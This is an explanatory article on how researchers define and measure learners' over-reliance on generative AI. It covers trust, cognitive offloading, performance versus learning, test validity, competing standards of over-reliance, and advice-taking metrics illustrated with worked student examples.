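# Measuring over-reliance on generative AI in learners

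## Reliance, offloading and what a measurement has to show

Over-reliance on generative AI means using a chatbot for so much of a task that the learner doesn't learn what the task was meant to teach. Researchers look for it with questionnaires, laboratory exercises, chat logs and tests, because it is hard to detect from finished work alone. For example, two students, Ana and Ben, each ask ChatGPT for a draft of an essay on the causes of the First World War. Ana looks up two of the draft's claims, removes one, moves the section on railway timetables to the front and rewrites most of the sentences. Ben changes only the title before submitting his. The two essays turn out equally good, so a marker who sees nothing else gives them the same grade.

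### What the two students did

Both students relied on the AI. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output or letting the AI do part of a task. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the AI will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that work on AI still draws on, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the system they are using. But trust does not fully determine reliance. Ben may think ChatGPT is poor at history and paste its draft anyway because the deadline is midnight. Another student may trust it completely and never open it, because her tutor forbids it.

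Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledged, although for simplicity they wrote about it as either on or off. Ana took a starting structure from the AI and Ben took everything. The word "reliance" doesn't specify how much is too much, so judging whether either of them relied too much requires a separate standard. Dependence is a lasting disposition that involves loss of control, distress or feeling unable to work without AI. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, argue for measuring it separately from reliance, since a student can hand over whole essays without any such emotional involvement.

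Ben's pasting is also an extreme case of cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define this as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind. Their everyday examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Offloading can impair memory even when the tool is a sheet of paper. In an experiment by Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading Information to an External Store*, people who expected to have their written word lists at the test recalled fewer of the words than people who expected to do without them. The first group also falsely remembered more words that had never been on the lists.

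The effect of offloading work to AI depends largely on which part of the work the learner hands over. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, call offloading beneficial when it removes a burden that has little to do with the lesson, such as checking grammar, and so leaves more attention for the argument. They call it detrimental when the learner hands over the work that builds knowledge, as with the request "write me an essay". The same task can fall into either category depending on its purpose. In a course on English grammar, checking grammar is part of the work that builds knowledge, so offloading it would be detrimental.

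Ana also noticed that a claim looked doubtful, decided to check it and judged that the draft's order was weak. Planning, monitoring and judging one's own thinking in this way is called metacognition. It affects offloading from the start, because people decide what to hand over partly by judging how well they would manage alone. *Development of cognitive offloading and the role of metacognitive control* notes that offloading well takes insight into both the task and one's own limits. A learner who does less of this planning and judging because the AI is there shows metacognitive disengagement. Ben's paste alone isn't enough to show disengagement, however clear the case looks, because he may have read the draft closely, found nothing wrong with it and left it alone.

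### Performance and learning

An essay's grade records performance, but the teacher presumably set the essay to help students learn. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge observable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. In *Mental Model of Human Learning*, Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as being able to use it in situations unlike those in which it was taught.

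Performance and learning can each change without the other. Soderstrom and Bjork recount a maze experiment from 1930 in which some rats wandered for ten days with no food at the end and made as many errors as rats that never got any. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there all along, so they had been learning the maze even though their performance had not improved.

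A geometry experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007) shows the opposite, which is more worrying for a teacher. Participants learned to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group worked through four problems on one shape before moving to the next, while another group worked on the shapes in random order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second group did better a week later, so judging the two methods by the practice session would have led to the wrong choice.

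None of these experiments involved AI, which widens the gap between performance and learning further. The geometry students at least produced their own practice answers, but ChatGPT wrote most of Ben's essay, so the essay is little evidence of what he could write in an exam next month. He might have learned a lot from reading the draft, and Ana might forget the railway timetables by Friday. To find out, we would have to test them later without the AI.

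Asking learners about their own learning is a poor substitute for measuring it. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) reviewed evidence that people often misunderstand how they learn and remember, and so misjudge and mismanage their own studying. AI can add to the confusion. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, a report for the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients under four teaching arrangements. Students who had AI support but no feedback scored lowest and felt most confident. The report gives no scores or group sizes for the study, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

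### Why "do you use AI?" no longer helps

Early surveys measured whether students used AI at all, and in the UK nearly all undergraduates now do. In HEPI's annual poll, the share who had used AI in at least one way was 66% in 2024, 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from 1,054 full-time students polled in December 2025, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. About 50 of them were non-users. Ana and Ben both belong with the other thousand, which is why Hossain and Nawmi conclude that dividing students into users and non-users no longer has diagnostic value.

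The 95% figure is loose because HEPI asked about AI used for any purpose, including hobbies, and its list of uses ranged from ChatGPT to Grammarly, Google Translate and automatic YouTube captions. Only 56% had used AI to generate text, down from 64% a year earlier. HEPI also changed its polling company after 2024, so some of the rise from 66% to 92% could be due to that change rather than to more students using AI. Still, a narrower question gave similar results. Stephenson and Armstrong report that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 89% in 2025 and just over half in 2024.

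Reported AI use also varies with place and question wording. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) asked students at the US college how often they had used a generative AI tool that school year. It found that 28% said never and only 13% said often or very often. Lodge and Loble cite nearly 80% of students using AI in Australia. A yes-or-no question can therefore still separate users from non-users on a campus, but it cannot distinguish Ana from Ben on any campus.

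One item in HEPI's survey comes closer. A quarter of students had generated text with AI and edited it before putting it into assessed work, as Ana did. Twelve percent had included AI text directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. But students could tick both options, and the question was about what they had *ever* done, so one pasted sentence in the first term counts the same as Ben's whole essay.

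### From a construct to a score

A researcher has to say what she wants to measure and then show that her numbers measure it. The attribute she wants to measure, such as reliance or metacognitive disengagement, is called the construct, and nobody can observe it directly. The score is the number she gets by applying a fixed rule to what a learner says or does, such as the average of twenty ratings, the share of an essay that matches the chatbot's text, or the marks on a test. She has to infer the construct from the score, and that inference can fail in several ways.

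One of them is plain inconsistency. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in a handbook of the testing field, treats reliability as the extent to which observed scores stay consistent over replications of the measurement procedure. Classical test theory puts this in a simple equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T, the average a person would get over endless repetitions, and a random error E:

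X = T + E

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Suppose scores on a reliance questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100, and a reliability of 0.84. Then 84 of the 100 units of variance reflect real differences between students and 16 are noise. The typical error in one student's score is the square root of 16, or 4 points. With errors of that size, a 20-point gap between two students would indicate a real difference, but a 3-point gap could be noise.

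Whether measurements taken in different weeks count as replications depends on the construct. If reliance is a stable habit, a student's score should stay about the same from week to week, and a jump in the week of a deadline is error. If the construct is reliance on AI for a particular essay, that jump is what the researcher wants to detect. Many questionnaire studies report only internal consistency, which shows how well the items agree with one another in a single sitting but not whether scores are stable over time.

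Reliability also doesn't account for errors that shift everyone's score in the same direction. If every student admits to half of the pasting they did, their ranking doesn't change and the reliability coefficient stays high, but every score is wrong. This is a failure of validity, which *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the *Standards* jointly. By their definition, a test can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. HEPI's 95% is decent evidence of how many UK undergraduates have used some form of AI. As a measure of reliance, it misses most of the construct because it doesn't measure how much work students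 hand over, and it includes irrelevant uses such as YouTube captions.

### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards* list five sources of evidence for an interpretation. A researcher might, for example, write a questionnaire on reliance in essay writing and want to know whether she can trust its scores.

A researcher checking a questionnaire on over-reliance would start with its content. If every item concerns spelling and grammar, the questionnaire misses students who get their thesis and argument from a chatbot, however well worded it is. Experts can compare the items with a list of the things students delegate and identify what is missing.

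Response processes are what people think and do when they answer a question. Ana and Ben might both agree strongly with "I check what the AI tells me", but in interviews Ana describes finding the source of a claim in the library, while Ben describes rereading the paragraph and thinking it sounded right, so their identical ratings refer to different behaviours. The same problem can affect people who score other people's work. Two researchers coding chat logs for signs of thought may be responding to good spelling.

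To assess internal structure, the researcher checks whether answers to the items correlate as her theory predicts. Suppose she believes that delegating work and checking the result are separate behaviours, so a student can do a lot of both. Answers to the checking items should then correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the delegating items. If answers to all the items rise and fall together, they don't support reporting separate scores for delegating and checking.

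To examine relations to other variables, a researcher has to compare reliance scores with data from outside the questionnaire. The scores should rise with the share of text that students actually took from a chatbot, and should be much less related to typing speed or a general liking for gadgets. If she also wants to claim that high scorers are learning less, she needs a separate measure of learning, such as an essay written in a room without AI, and higher reliance scores have to predict worse results on it.

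Consequences are the hardest to handle. A university might use a score to pick out students for a misconduct interview. One student in HEPI's survey described the "anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" in case they looked like AI, and another worried constantly despite never having written an assignment with it. Under the *Standards*, such harm counts against the interpretation of a score only when it results from a flaw in the measure. A score that goes up with a wide vocabulary is measuring something other than AI use, and the students' fear is evidence of that. If the score is accurate and students dislike being caught, their dislike doesn't change what the score means, though the university may still have good reasons to drop it.

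Not every claim needs evidence from all five sources, but each claim needs support for every step it relies on. Plenty of evidence for one step does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. Published work tends to be uneven. Hossain and Nawmi organised the testing of their questionnaire around this framework, gathering evidence from four sources and leaving consequences to later research.

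### The families of measure

Researchers have tried to measure reliance and disengagement in several ways, each of which provides a different kind of evidence. Some studies use several of these measures on the same learners to see whether the results agree.

| Family | What the learner does | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-taking tasks | Answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again | Behaviour at a single decision, often with a known right answer |
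| Self-report scales | Rates statements about habits, attitudes or feelings | The learner's own account |
| Trace data | Works on a task while software logs messages, edits, pastes and timings | A record of activity |
| Measures of self-monitoring | Predicts a score, rates confidence or thinks aloud while working | Judgements to compare with actual results, and signs of planning and checking |
| Unassisted tests | Works without AI after a period in which some learners had it | Performance that is the learner's own |

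## When reliance becomes over-reliance

Research on AI users contains four standards for judging whether a student relies too much on AI, and the same student can be over-reliant under one but not another. Under the wrong-output standard, learners over-rely when they accept something false or faulty from the AI. Under the lost-learning standard, they over-rely when they end up knowing less than they would have without it. Under the skipped-thinking standard, they over-rely when they let the AI do the thinking that the task is meant to exercise. Under the lost-control standard, they over-rely when they cannot stop using the AI or cannot function without it.

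### Accepting wrong output

The wrong-output standard comes from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See recommended matching people's trust to what the system can do.

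Studies of AI now apply the same idea to single pieces of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers have several formulas for scoring the two. The review also warns against mistaking agreement for good judgement. If an AI is right 95 times in 100, a person who accepts everything will also be right 95 times, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts and colleagues (2025) applied this standard in a controlled experiment where students solved Python programming problems with an assistant that gave both accurate and misleading recommendations. Following a misleading recommendation counted as over-reliance, and rejecting a helpful one counted as under-reliance.

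This standard works well when a task has a right answer. Hossain and Nawmi point out that an essay doesn't have one, and that the worry about students is more about their development over time than the accuracy of any one decision. The standard also depends on the AI making mistakes. As AI improves, students have fewer wrong outputs to accept, so measured over-reliance could fall towards zero even if they learn nothing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a more capable system's errors are harder to spot because everything it produces looks convincing. That may be true, but the standard still doesn't help a teacher whose students are copying correct answers.

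### Losing learning, thinking or control

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcomes. A person over-relies if she uses the AI and doesn't achieve what she wanted, and under-relies if she fails without it but would have succeeded with it. For a learner, the outcome would be knowledge or skill, which may take weeks to show. But their definition wrongly counts a student as over-reliant if she used AI and failed an exam she would have failed anyway.

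*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) proposes comparing a person after one history of AI use with the same person after an alternative history, because people also change through practice and the passing of time. Suppose a student scores 50 on a test in September and 60 in December, after a term with a chatbot. If she would have reached 70 without it, the chatbot lowered her December score by 10 points, even though she improved over the term. If she would have reached 55, the chatbot raised her score by 5 points. The alternative history can also include AI, so a researcher can compare a chatbot that gives answers with one that gives hints.

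Researchers can apply the skipped-thinking standard to what the learner did during the task, without a later test. *RelianceScope* (2026), a framework for studying how students use chatbots in problem solving, comes close to this standard. It treats over-reliance as losing agency over one's learning and choosing ineffective ways of engaging with the material, and sets aside whether students can filter out wrong information. However, skipped thinking predicts lost learning but does not prove it, because a student can skip one exercise and learn the same thing from the next.

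Loss of control concerns a pattern that lasts beyond a single task. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from "overdependence", habitually substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) defined over-reliance on companion chatbots as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They rejected a threshold based on intensity because it would have required them to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

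One study of 114 conversations donated by 110 adults found at least one behaviour relevant to over-reliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. Most conversations with a warning sign therefore contained no visible harm, although a transcript would miss any harm that happened elsewhere. The percentages apply to adults seeking company, not to students doing homework. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, also looks beyond the amount of use and defines over-reliance by how people evaluate and act on AI output.

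### Five students, four standards

Five more students make different choices about using AI. Carla copies a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational from ChatGPT into her homework, and every line is correct. Dev, who is dyslexic, has an AI correct the spelling in all his history essays. Ella gets stuck on a quadratic equation, studies an AI's worked example and solves the next equation alone. Femi is training as an accountant and will work with AI that drafts depreciation schedules, which spread the cost of an asset over several years. He practises by checking its drafts. Greta refuses all help and is still stuck at midnight on the equation Ella has finished.

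| Student | Wrong output | Lost learning | Skipped thinking | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla: copied proof | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Dev: spelling corrected | No | Not in history | Not in history | Only if needing an aid counts |
| Ella: worked example | No | Probably not | On one equation at most | No |
| Femi: AI in his future job | Only if he misses an error | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | No |
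| Greta: no help | No | No | No | No |

The standards differ most clearly on Carla's case. She accepted nothing false, but she did none of the proving, which was the purpose of the homework. She probably learned less as a result, unless she would otherwise have left the question blank.

Dev uses AI more regularly than Carla, yet in a history course he hands over nothing that the course is meant to teach. His essays would get worse without the AI, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reject the inference from such a drop to a loss of control. Doing worse without a useful tool is not in itself evidence that using it harmed the person, just as people who read badly without their glasses have not damaged their eyesight by wearing them. To show loss of control, a researcher would need further evidence, such as distress or failed attempts to cut down.

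Ella's teacher could object that she skipped the thinking on one equation. If the teacher had already taught the method and set the equations as practice, Ella missed one round of practice. If the aim was to introduce the method, studying an example was a reasonable way to learn it. Solving the next equation straight afterwards is still performance during practice, so the table supports only the conclusion that she probably lost nothing.

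Whether Femi is over-relying on AI depends on what a trainee accountant should be able to do. In *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026) write separate learning outcomes for work with and without AI. One of their accounting outcomes is to calculate depreciation schedules by two standard methods, and another is to verify schedules that an AI has produced, find the errors and judge whether the method suits the asset. Femi has skipped the work if his course aims to teach calculation, but he is practising what he needs if it aims to teach verification.

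Greta passes all four standards but learns nothing from her evening, which is a case of disuse. According to Lodge and Loble, recognising that you are stuck and need help is one of the few learning skills that carry over between subjects, and Greta isn't using it. A scale that always treats less reliance as better would rank her above Ella.

### Beneficial and harmful offloading

Lodge and Loble explain the difference between Carla and Ella with cognitive load theory, an account of teaching based on the limits of working memory, which can hold perhaps four new elements at once. Some of the effort in a lesson, called intrinsic load, comes from the difficulty of the material. The rest, called extraneous load, comes from things like confusing instructions or a badly laid out worksheet. Offloading helps when it removes extraneous load or breaks the material into manageable steps, as when a student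 asks an AI to explain the quadratic formula in a different way. It is harmful when the AI takes over the intrinsic work, as when a student asks, "What is the answer to this problem?"

Lodge and Loble cite a study of 240 students by Hong and colleagues as evidence that offloading can help. One group learned to leave brainstorming and grammar to AI and concentrate on analysis and evaluation, and its critical thinking improved more than that of the control groups. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to groups. The students also received explicit teaching about where to put their effort, so the teaching may explain more of the gain than the offloading does.

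The boundary between the two kinds of load is also open to dispute. Lodge and Loble consider it beneficial to ask an AI to brainstorm counter-arguments to one's thesis. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, are much warier of using AI to generate ideas. They argue that coming up with ideas is itself a form of creative thinking that students need to practise, although many students and some universities consider it acceptable to use AI for this. Both positions can be right about different assignments. Finding counter-arguments is part of what students in a debating class are there to learn, but choosing a topic for the final report in a statistical methods course may distract students from learning the methods.

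What a student does with the AI's output also matters. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that a student who gets a counter-argument from an AI and uses it to revise her claim may exercise more judgement than one who writes a shallow paragraph unaided. A list of permitted and forbidden prompts would not capture this difference.

### Why no single cut-off fits every task

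Reliance is excessive only relative to a standard, and for learners that standard depends on what they are trying to learn. Learning goals differ between tasks and change as students advance, so no single amount of reliance marks the start of over-reliance in every case.

A university might flag any essay in which more than 30% of the sentences have passed through a chatbot. Dev, who runs every sentence through one, would score 100% every time. A classmate who asks for a thesis and a detailed outline, then writes every sentence himself, would score 0% even though the chatbot supplied his argument. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that clears Dev would also clear his classmate.

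Research on calculators suggests that the learner's stage matters too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research through the 1980s, which found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching did not harm students' pencil-and-paper skills, except in grade 4. This may be because children of nine or ten are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them, although a single exceptional grade is weak evidence. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress also distinguishes between mathematics questions, classifying them as calculator-inactive, calculator-neutral or calculator-active.

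Students need some abilities whatever they study, such as reading with understanding and noticing a doubtful claim. This justifies setting a minimum level of ability but not a maximum amount of AI use, since two students can reach the same level with very different amounts of help. Even the minimum is hard to define across subjects. Lodge and Loble argue that critical thinking mostly depends on knowledge of a particular field. A historian judges a source by knowing its context, and a scientist finds the flaw in a method by knowing how experiments work. A test of whether students can judge AI output would therefore have to differ between history and chemistry.

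The objection does show an exception to the argument. Loss of control is a problem regardless of any learning goal, as when a student panics whenever ChatGPT is down.

Another objection, that a teacher can set a cut-off within one course, is correct. She knows the goal and the kind of task, so she can permit AI for checking algebra but not for choosing a method of proof. She can also set a pass mark for judging AI output. Ayodele and colleagues suggest giving students AI-written summaries with three to five deliberate errors and requiring them to find most of the errors without outside references. They say that the exact pass mark, such as three or four errors out of five, needs testing and will vary by discipline and context. Yao similarly argues that some assessment tasks should exclude AI, that others should include it because the profession already uses it, and that the rule should depend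 on the ability the assessment certifies.

The argument therefore rules out a universal limit on the amount of AI use, but not local cut-offs, minimum levels of ability or general warning signs of lost control. Researchers who label students "over-reliant" for scoring above 60 on a questionnaire have to specify which tasks and what loss they mean, and then show that students above that score suffer the loss more than students below it.

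### Is unaided ability the right goal?

The lost-learning standard usually leads researchers to test students without AI. But if AI will always be available, it is less obvious that students need unaided ability. Ayodele and colleagues note that a student entering university in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and work until about 2065, almost entirely in a world where professionals think with AI. Some philosophers go further and argue that an external tool can be part of a person's thinking, so that unaided performance isn't the only legitimate benchmark. Society has also let many skills go without regret. As Yao observes, most people no longer calculate with logarithm tables or navigate by the stars.

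Kelly and Burkell argue that students, at least in the earlier stages of education, should delay using AI for complex work so that they learn basic skills without it, teachers can see what they have learned, and they can later work well with AI. They accept that calculators were a reasonable trade-off and that there is little evidence of damage to arithmetic skills. Students also usually learn arithmetic before using a calculator for it. They worry more about satellite navigation, because new drivers who always use it may never learn to find their way without it. A review they cite links heavier GPS use with poorer knowledge of the environment, but the relationship runs both ways, since people who navigate badly also use GPS more.

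Generative AI can take over a wider range of thinking than either tool. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow, whereas language models are less reliable and could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together. The concern about reliability weakens as models improve, but the concern about judgement remains because people need judgement to evaluate any source of information, including an AI.

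Yao tests the case for learning by imagining an AI that perfectly carries out every task people specify. People would still have to decide which goals to pursue, give reasons for what they did with the results, and challenge or refuse decisions made in their name. On this view, a student can have help writing an essay but must be able to defend its central claim. Yao's argument is conceptual and provides no evidence on how much delegation would erode these abilities, but it gives a reason to value learning even if AI makes no mistakes.

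Those who design education around AI also keep some role for unaided ability. Ayodele and colleagues argue that people usually need to understand a task themselves before they can supervise an AI doing it. They accept AI-assisted practice first if the support fades, the student knows it is temporary, and she can eventually do the task alone. They make the testable prediction that students who first pass thresholds for unaided performance should do better in the long run, but they don't report testing it.

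Peh and colleagues reach a similar position when considering employers, who want to know how well someone works with AI. If a candidate can paste the task into an AI and submit its reply, the score measures the AI rather than the candidate. They therefore want tasks that the AI cannot pass alone, and a check of the candidate's own understanding without AI. Such tasks are hard to write. In about 700 simulated runs, a current model overcame many of the familiar ways of making a task difficult.

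The dispute is thus mostly about which abilities students need without AI, and when. The case for unaided ability is strong for a child learning arithmetic or a first-year student learning to build an argument, because later work with AI depends on it. Femi needs to recognise a bad depreciation schedule more than he needs to calculate one quickly by hand. His employer would learn more by giving him a schedule that uses the wrong method and asking him to find the fault without AI than by timing his arithmetic.

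## Tasks with a known best answer: following advice and choosing to offload

Over-reliance is easiest to score when the researcher knows what the learner should have done. In an advice-taking task, each question has a right answer, so the researcher can count how often the learner accepts a wrong suggestion. In a laboratory offloading task, the researcher offers one reward for working from memory and another for using a tool, then calculates which choice would have earned more.

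### Answering twice

The standard advice-taking procedure comes from older research on how people use each other's advice. A student answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. The first answer lets the researcher distinguish a student who followed the AI from one who already agreed with it.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far she moved towards the advice. They call this the weight of advice:

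weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, sees the AI's answer of 300 and settles on 250. She moved 50 of the 100 metres towards the AI's answer, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A student who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. For questions with a fixed set of options, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and take the AI's.

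Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good. The student scores 0.5 whether the bridge is really 300 metres long, in which case she moved too little, or 200 metres long, in which case she shouldn't have moved at all.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built the quality of the advice into the score by using two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers where the AI was right

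relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers where the AI was wrong

A low first ratio indicates under-reliance, because the student is turning down corrections, while a low second ratio indicates over-reliance, because she is giving up right answers. Both ratios exclude questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start, since an unchanged answer there could reflect either reliance on the AI or confidence in herself. Other researchers have used both ratios, for example in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024).

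Merging the two ratios into one score would hide trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their mistakes than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain, with intervals from near zero to about 33% for the gain and 25% for the loss.

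Researchers also disagree about what to call the outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists three sets of labels for the same patterns of answers. When a student starts out wrong, receives correct advice and ends up right, the label is appropriate reliance in one set, correct AI reliance in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance across studies therefore has to check which cases each study counted.

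### When only three questions count

Suppose Hana answers 40 true-or-false questions with an AI that is right on 36 of them. Alone, she gets 24 right and 16 wrong.

| Hana's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | What Hana does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21 | Keeps her answers | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Adopts all 15 corrections | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Keeps 1, gives up 2 | 1 |
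| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/15, or 1, and her relative self-reliance is 1/3. The second ratio suggests serious over-reliance, but it is based on three questions. One different decision would have changed it to 0 or 2/3, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

Hana also does well overall, finishing with 37 right answers, compared with 24 on her own and 36 for the AI. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Hana meets that definition, even though she gave up two of the three right answers that the AI contradicted.

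More accurate models make the shortage of informative questions worse. Hana's AI was wrong on 10% of the questions, and she had first answered three-quarters of those correctly. At that rate, she would have to answer 400 questions to produce 30 informative ones. If the AI were wrong on 1%, she would have to answer 4,000, and probably more. Questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for students too, and those that students first answer wrong provide no evidence for this ratio.

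Pooling students' answers solves part of the problem. A hundred students like Hana would provide 300 informative answers, enough to estimate the group's average but still only three per student. If they all take the same quiz, those answers also concern the same few AI errors, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot.

### Planting errors

To get more informative cases, researchers can raise the AI's error rate by choosing questions it gets wrong or by writing false advice themselves. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86% accuracy, but they chose 16 reviews of which it had classified eight correctly and eight incorrectly. They recruited 200 people online, paid them 12 cents extra for each correct answer and did not tell them how accurate the AI was. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the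 words that had influenced it.

People who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and kept 71.9% of their right answers when it was wrong, giving up the other 28.1%. They therefore switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds rather than good at spotting errors. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. The task was also very hard for participants, who classified 55.5% of the reviews correctly on their own, when guessing would have got them 50%.

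Highlighting the influential words raised the first ratio to 38.9%. The second ratio was 69.5%, too close to the other group's to indicate a real difference. Although the advice was wrong on half the reviews, each participant had answered only about four of those correctly on their own.

A high error rate can also change the behaviour being measured. In the same experiment, people who trusted the AI more adopted more of its corrections and gave up more of their own right answers. If students notice planted errors and lose trust, they will look less over-reliant in the laboratory than they are with their usual chatbot. Schemmer and colleagues' participants received no feedback during the 16 reviews, so they had little opportunity to notice errors. But the advice on those reviews was no better than chance, and how people treat such advice is weak evidence of how they treat advice that is right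 99% of the time.

The mistakes a researcher invents may also be cruder than the ones a model makes by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues still recommend planting errors when studying fluent chatbots, and recording whether people check what they read. Planting one or two errors among forty answers would disturb trust less than planting twenty, but the researcher would then have to judge each student on only one or two questions.

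### Following too often or following the wrong advice

Suppose Idris takes Hana's quiz and starts with the same answers. He and the AI disagree on 18 questions, and he follows it on 15. The AI was right on 15 of the 18, so he followed it the right number of times. But he accepted its advice on all three questions it got wrong and rejected it on three it got right. He finishes with 33 right answers, three fewer than if he had copied the AI throughout.

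*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes Hana's problem from Idris's. It defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. It compares this with how often an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right, would choose the AI's answer. A person over-relies if she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

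Guo and colleagues then divide the lost score into two parts. Reliance loss is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the score lost by following it on the wrong questions. To separate them, they calculate the best score a student could get by following the AI exactly as often as the real student did but choosing the questions perfectly. An ideal student would get 39 questions right on Hana's quiz, missing only the one that Hana and the AI both got wrong.

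| Student | Followed the AI when they disagreed | Final score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 17 of 18 | 37 | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Idris | 15 of 18 | 33 | 39 | 0 | 6 |

To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the ideal score and the higher of the scores that the student and the AI get working alone. Here that gap is 39 − 36 = 3 points, so Hana's reliance loss becomes 0.67 and Idris's discrimination loss becomes 2. The ideal score is 39 only if the questions contain enough information to identify every piece of bad advice. Guo and colleagues treat such an estimate as an upper limit and also calculate a more cautious one by grouping similar cases.

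The two students need different help. Hana should follow the AI slightly less often. Idris needs a way to tell which answers to check, and a general warning to trust the AI less could lead him to reject even more good advice.

Idris's problem may be the more common one. Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that the AI's explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the lost score came from following it on the wrong questions.

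The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests that explanations still don't solve this. Adding them raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues also avoid judging each decision by its outcome. If a student is guessing and the AI is right nine times in ten, following it is sensible even on a question the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' ratio would count that decision as over-reliance, although the student had no better option.

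Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the answer-first procedure may itself make people look less over-reliant. Guo and colleagues found some support for this when they reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed it at a rate closer to the ideal than people who saw it from the start, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

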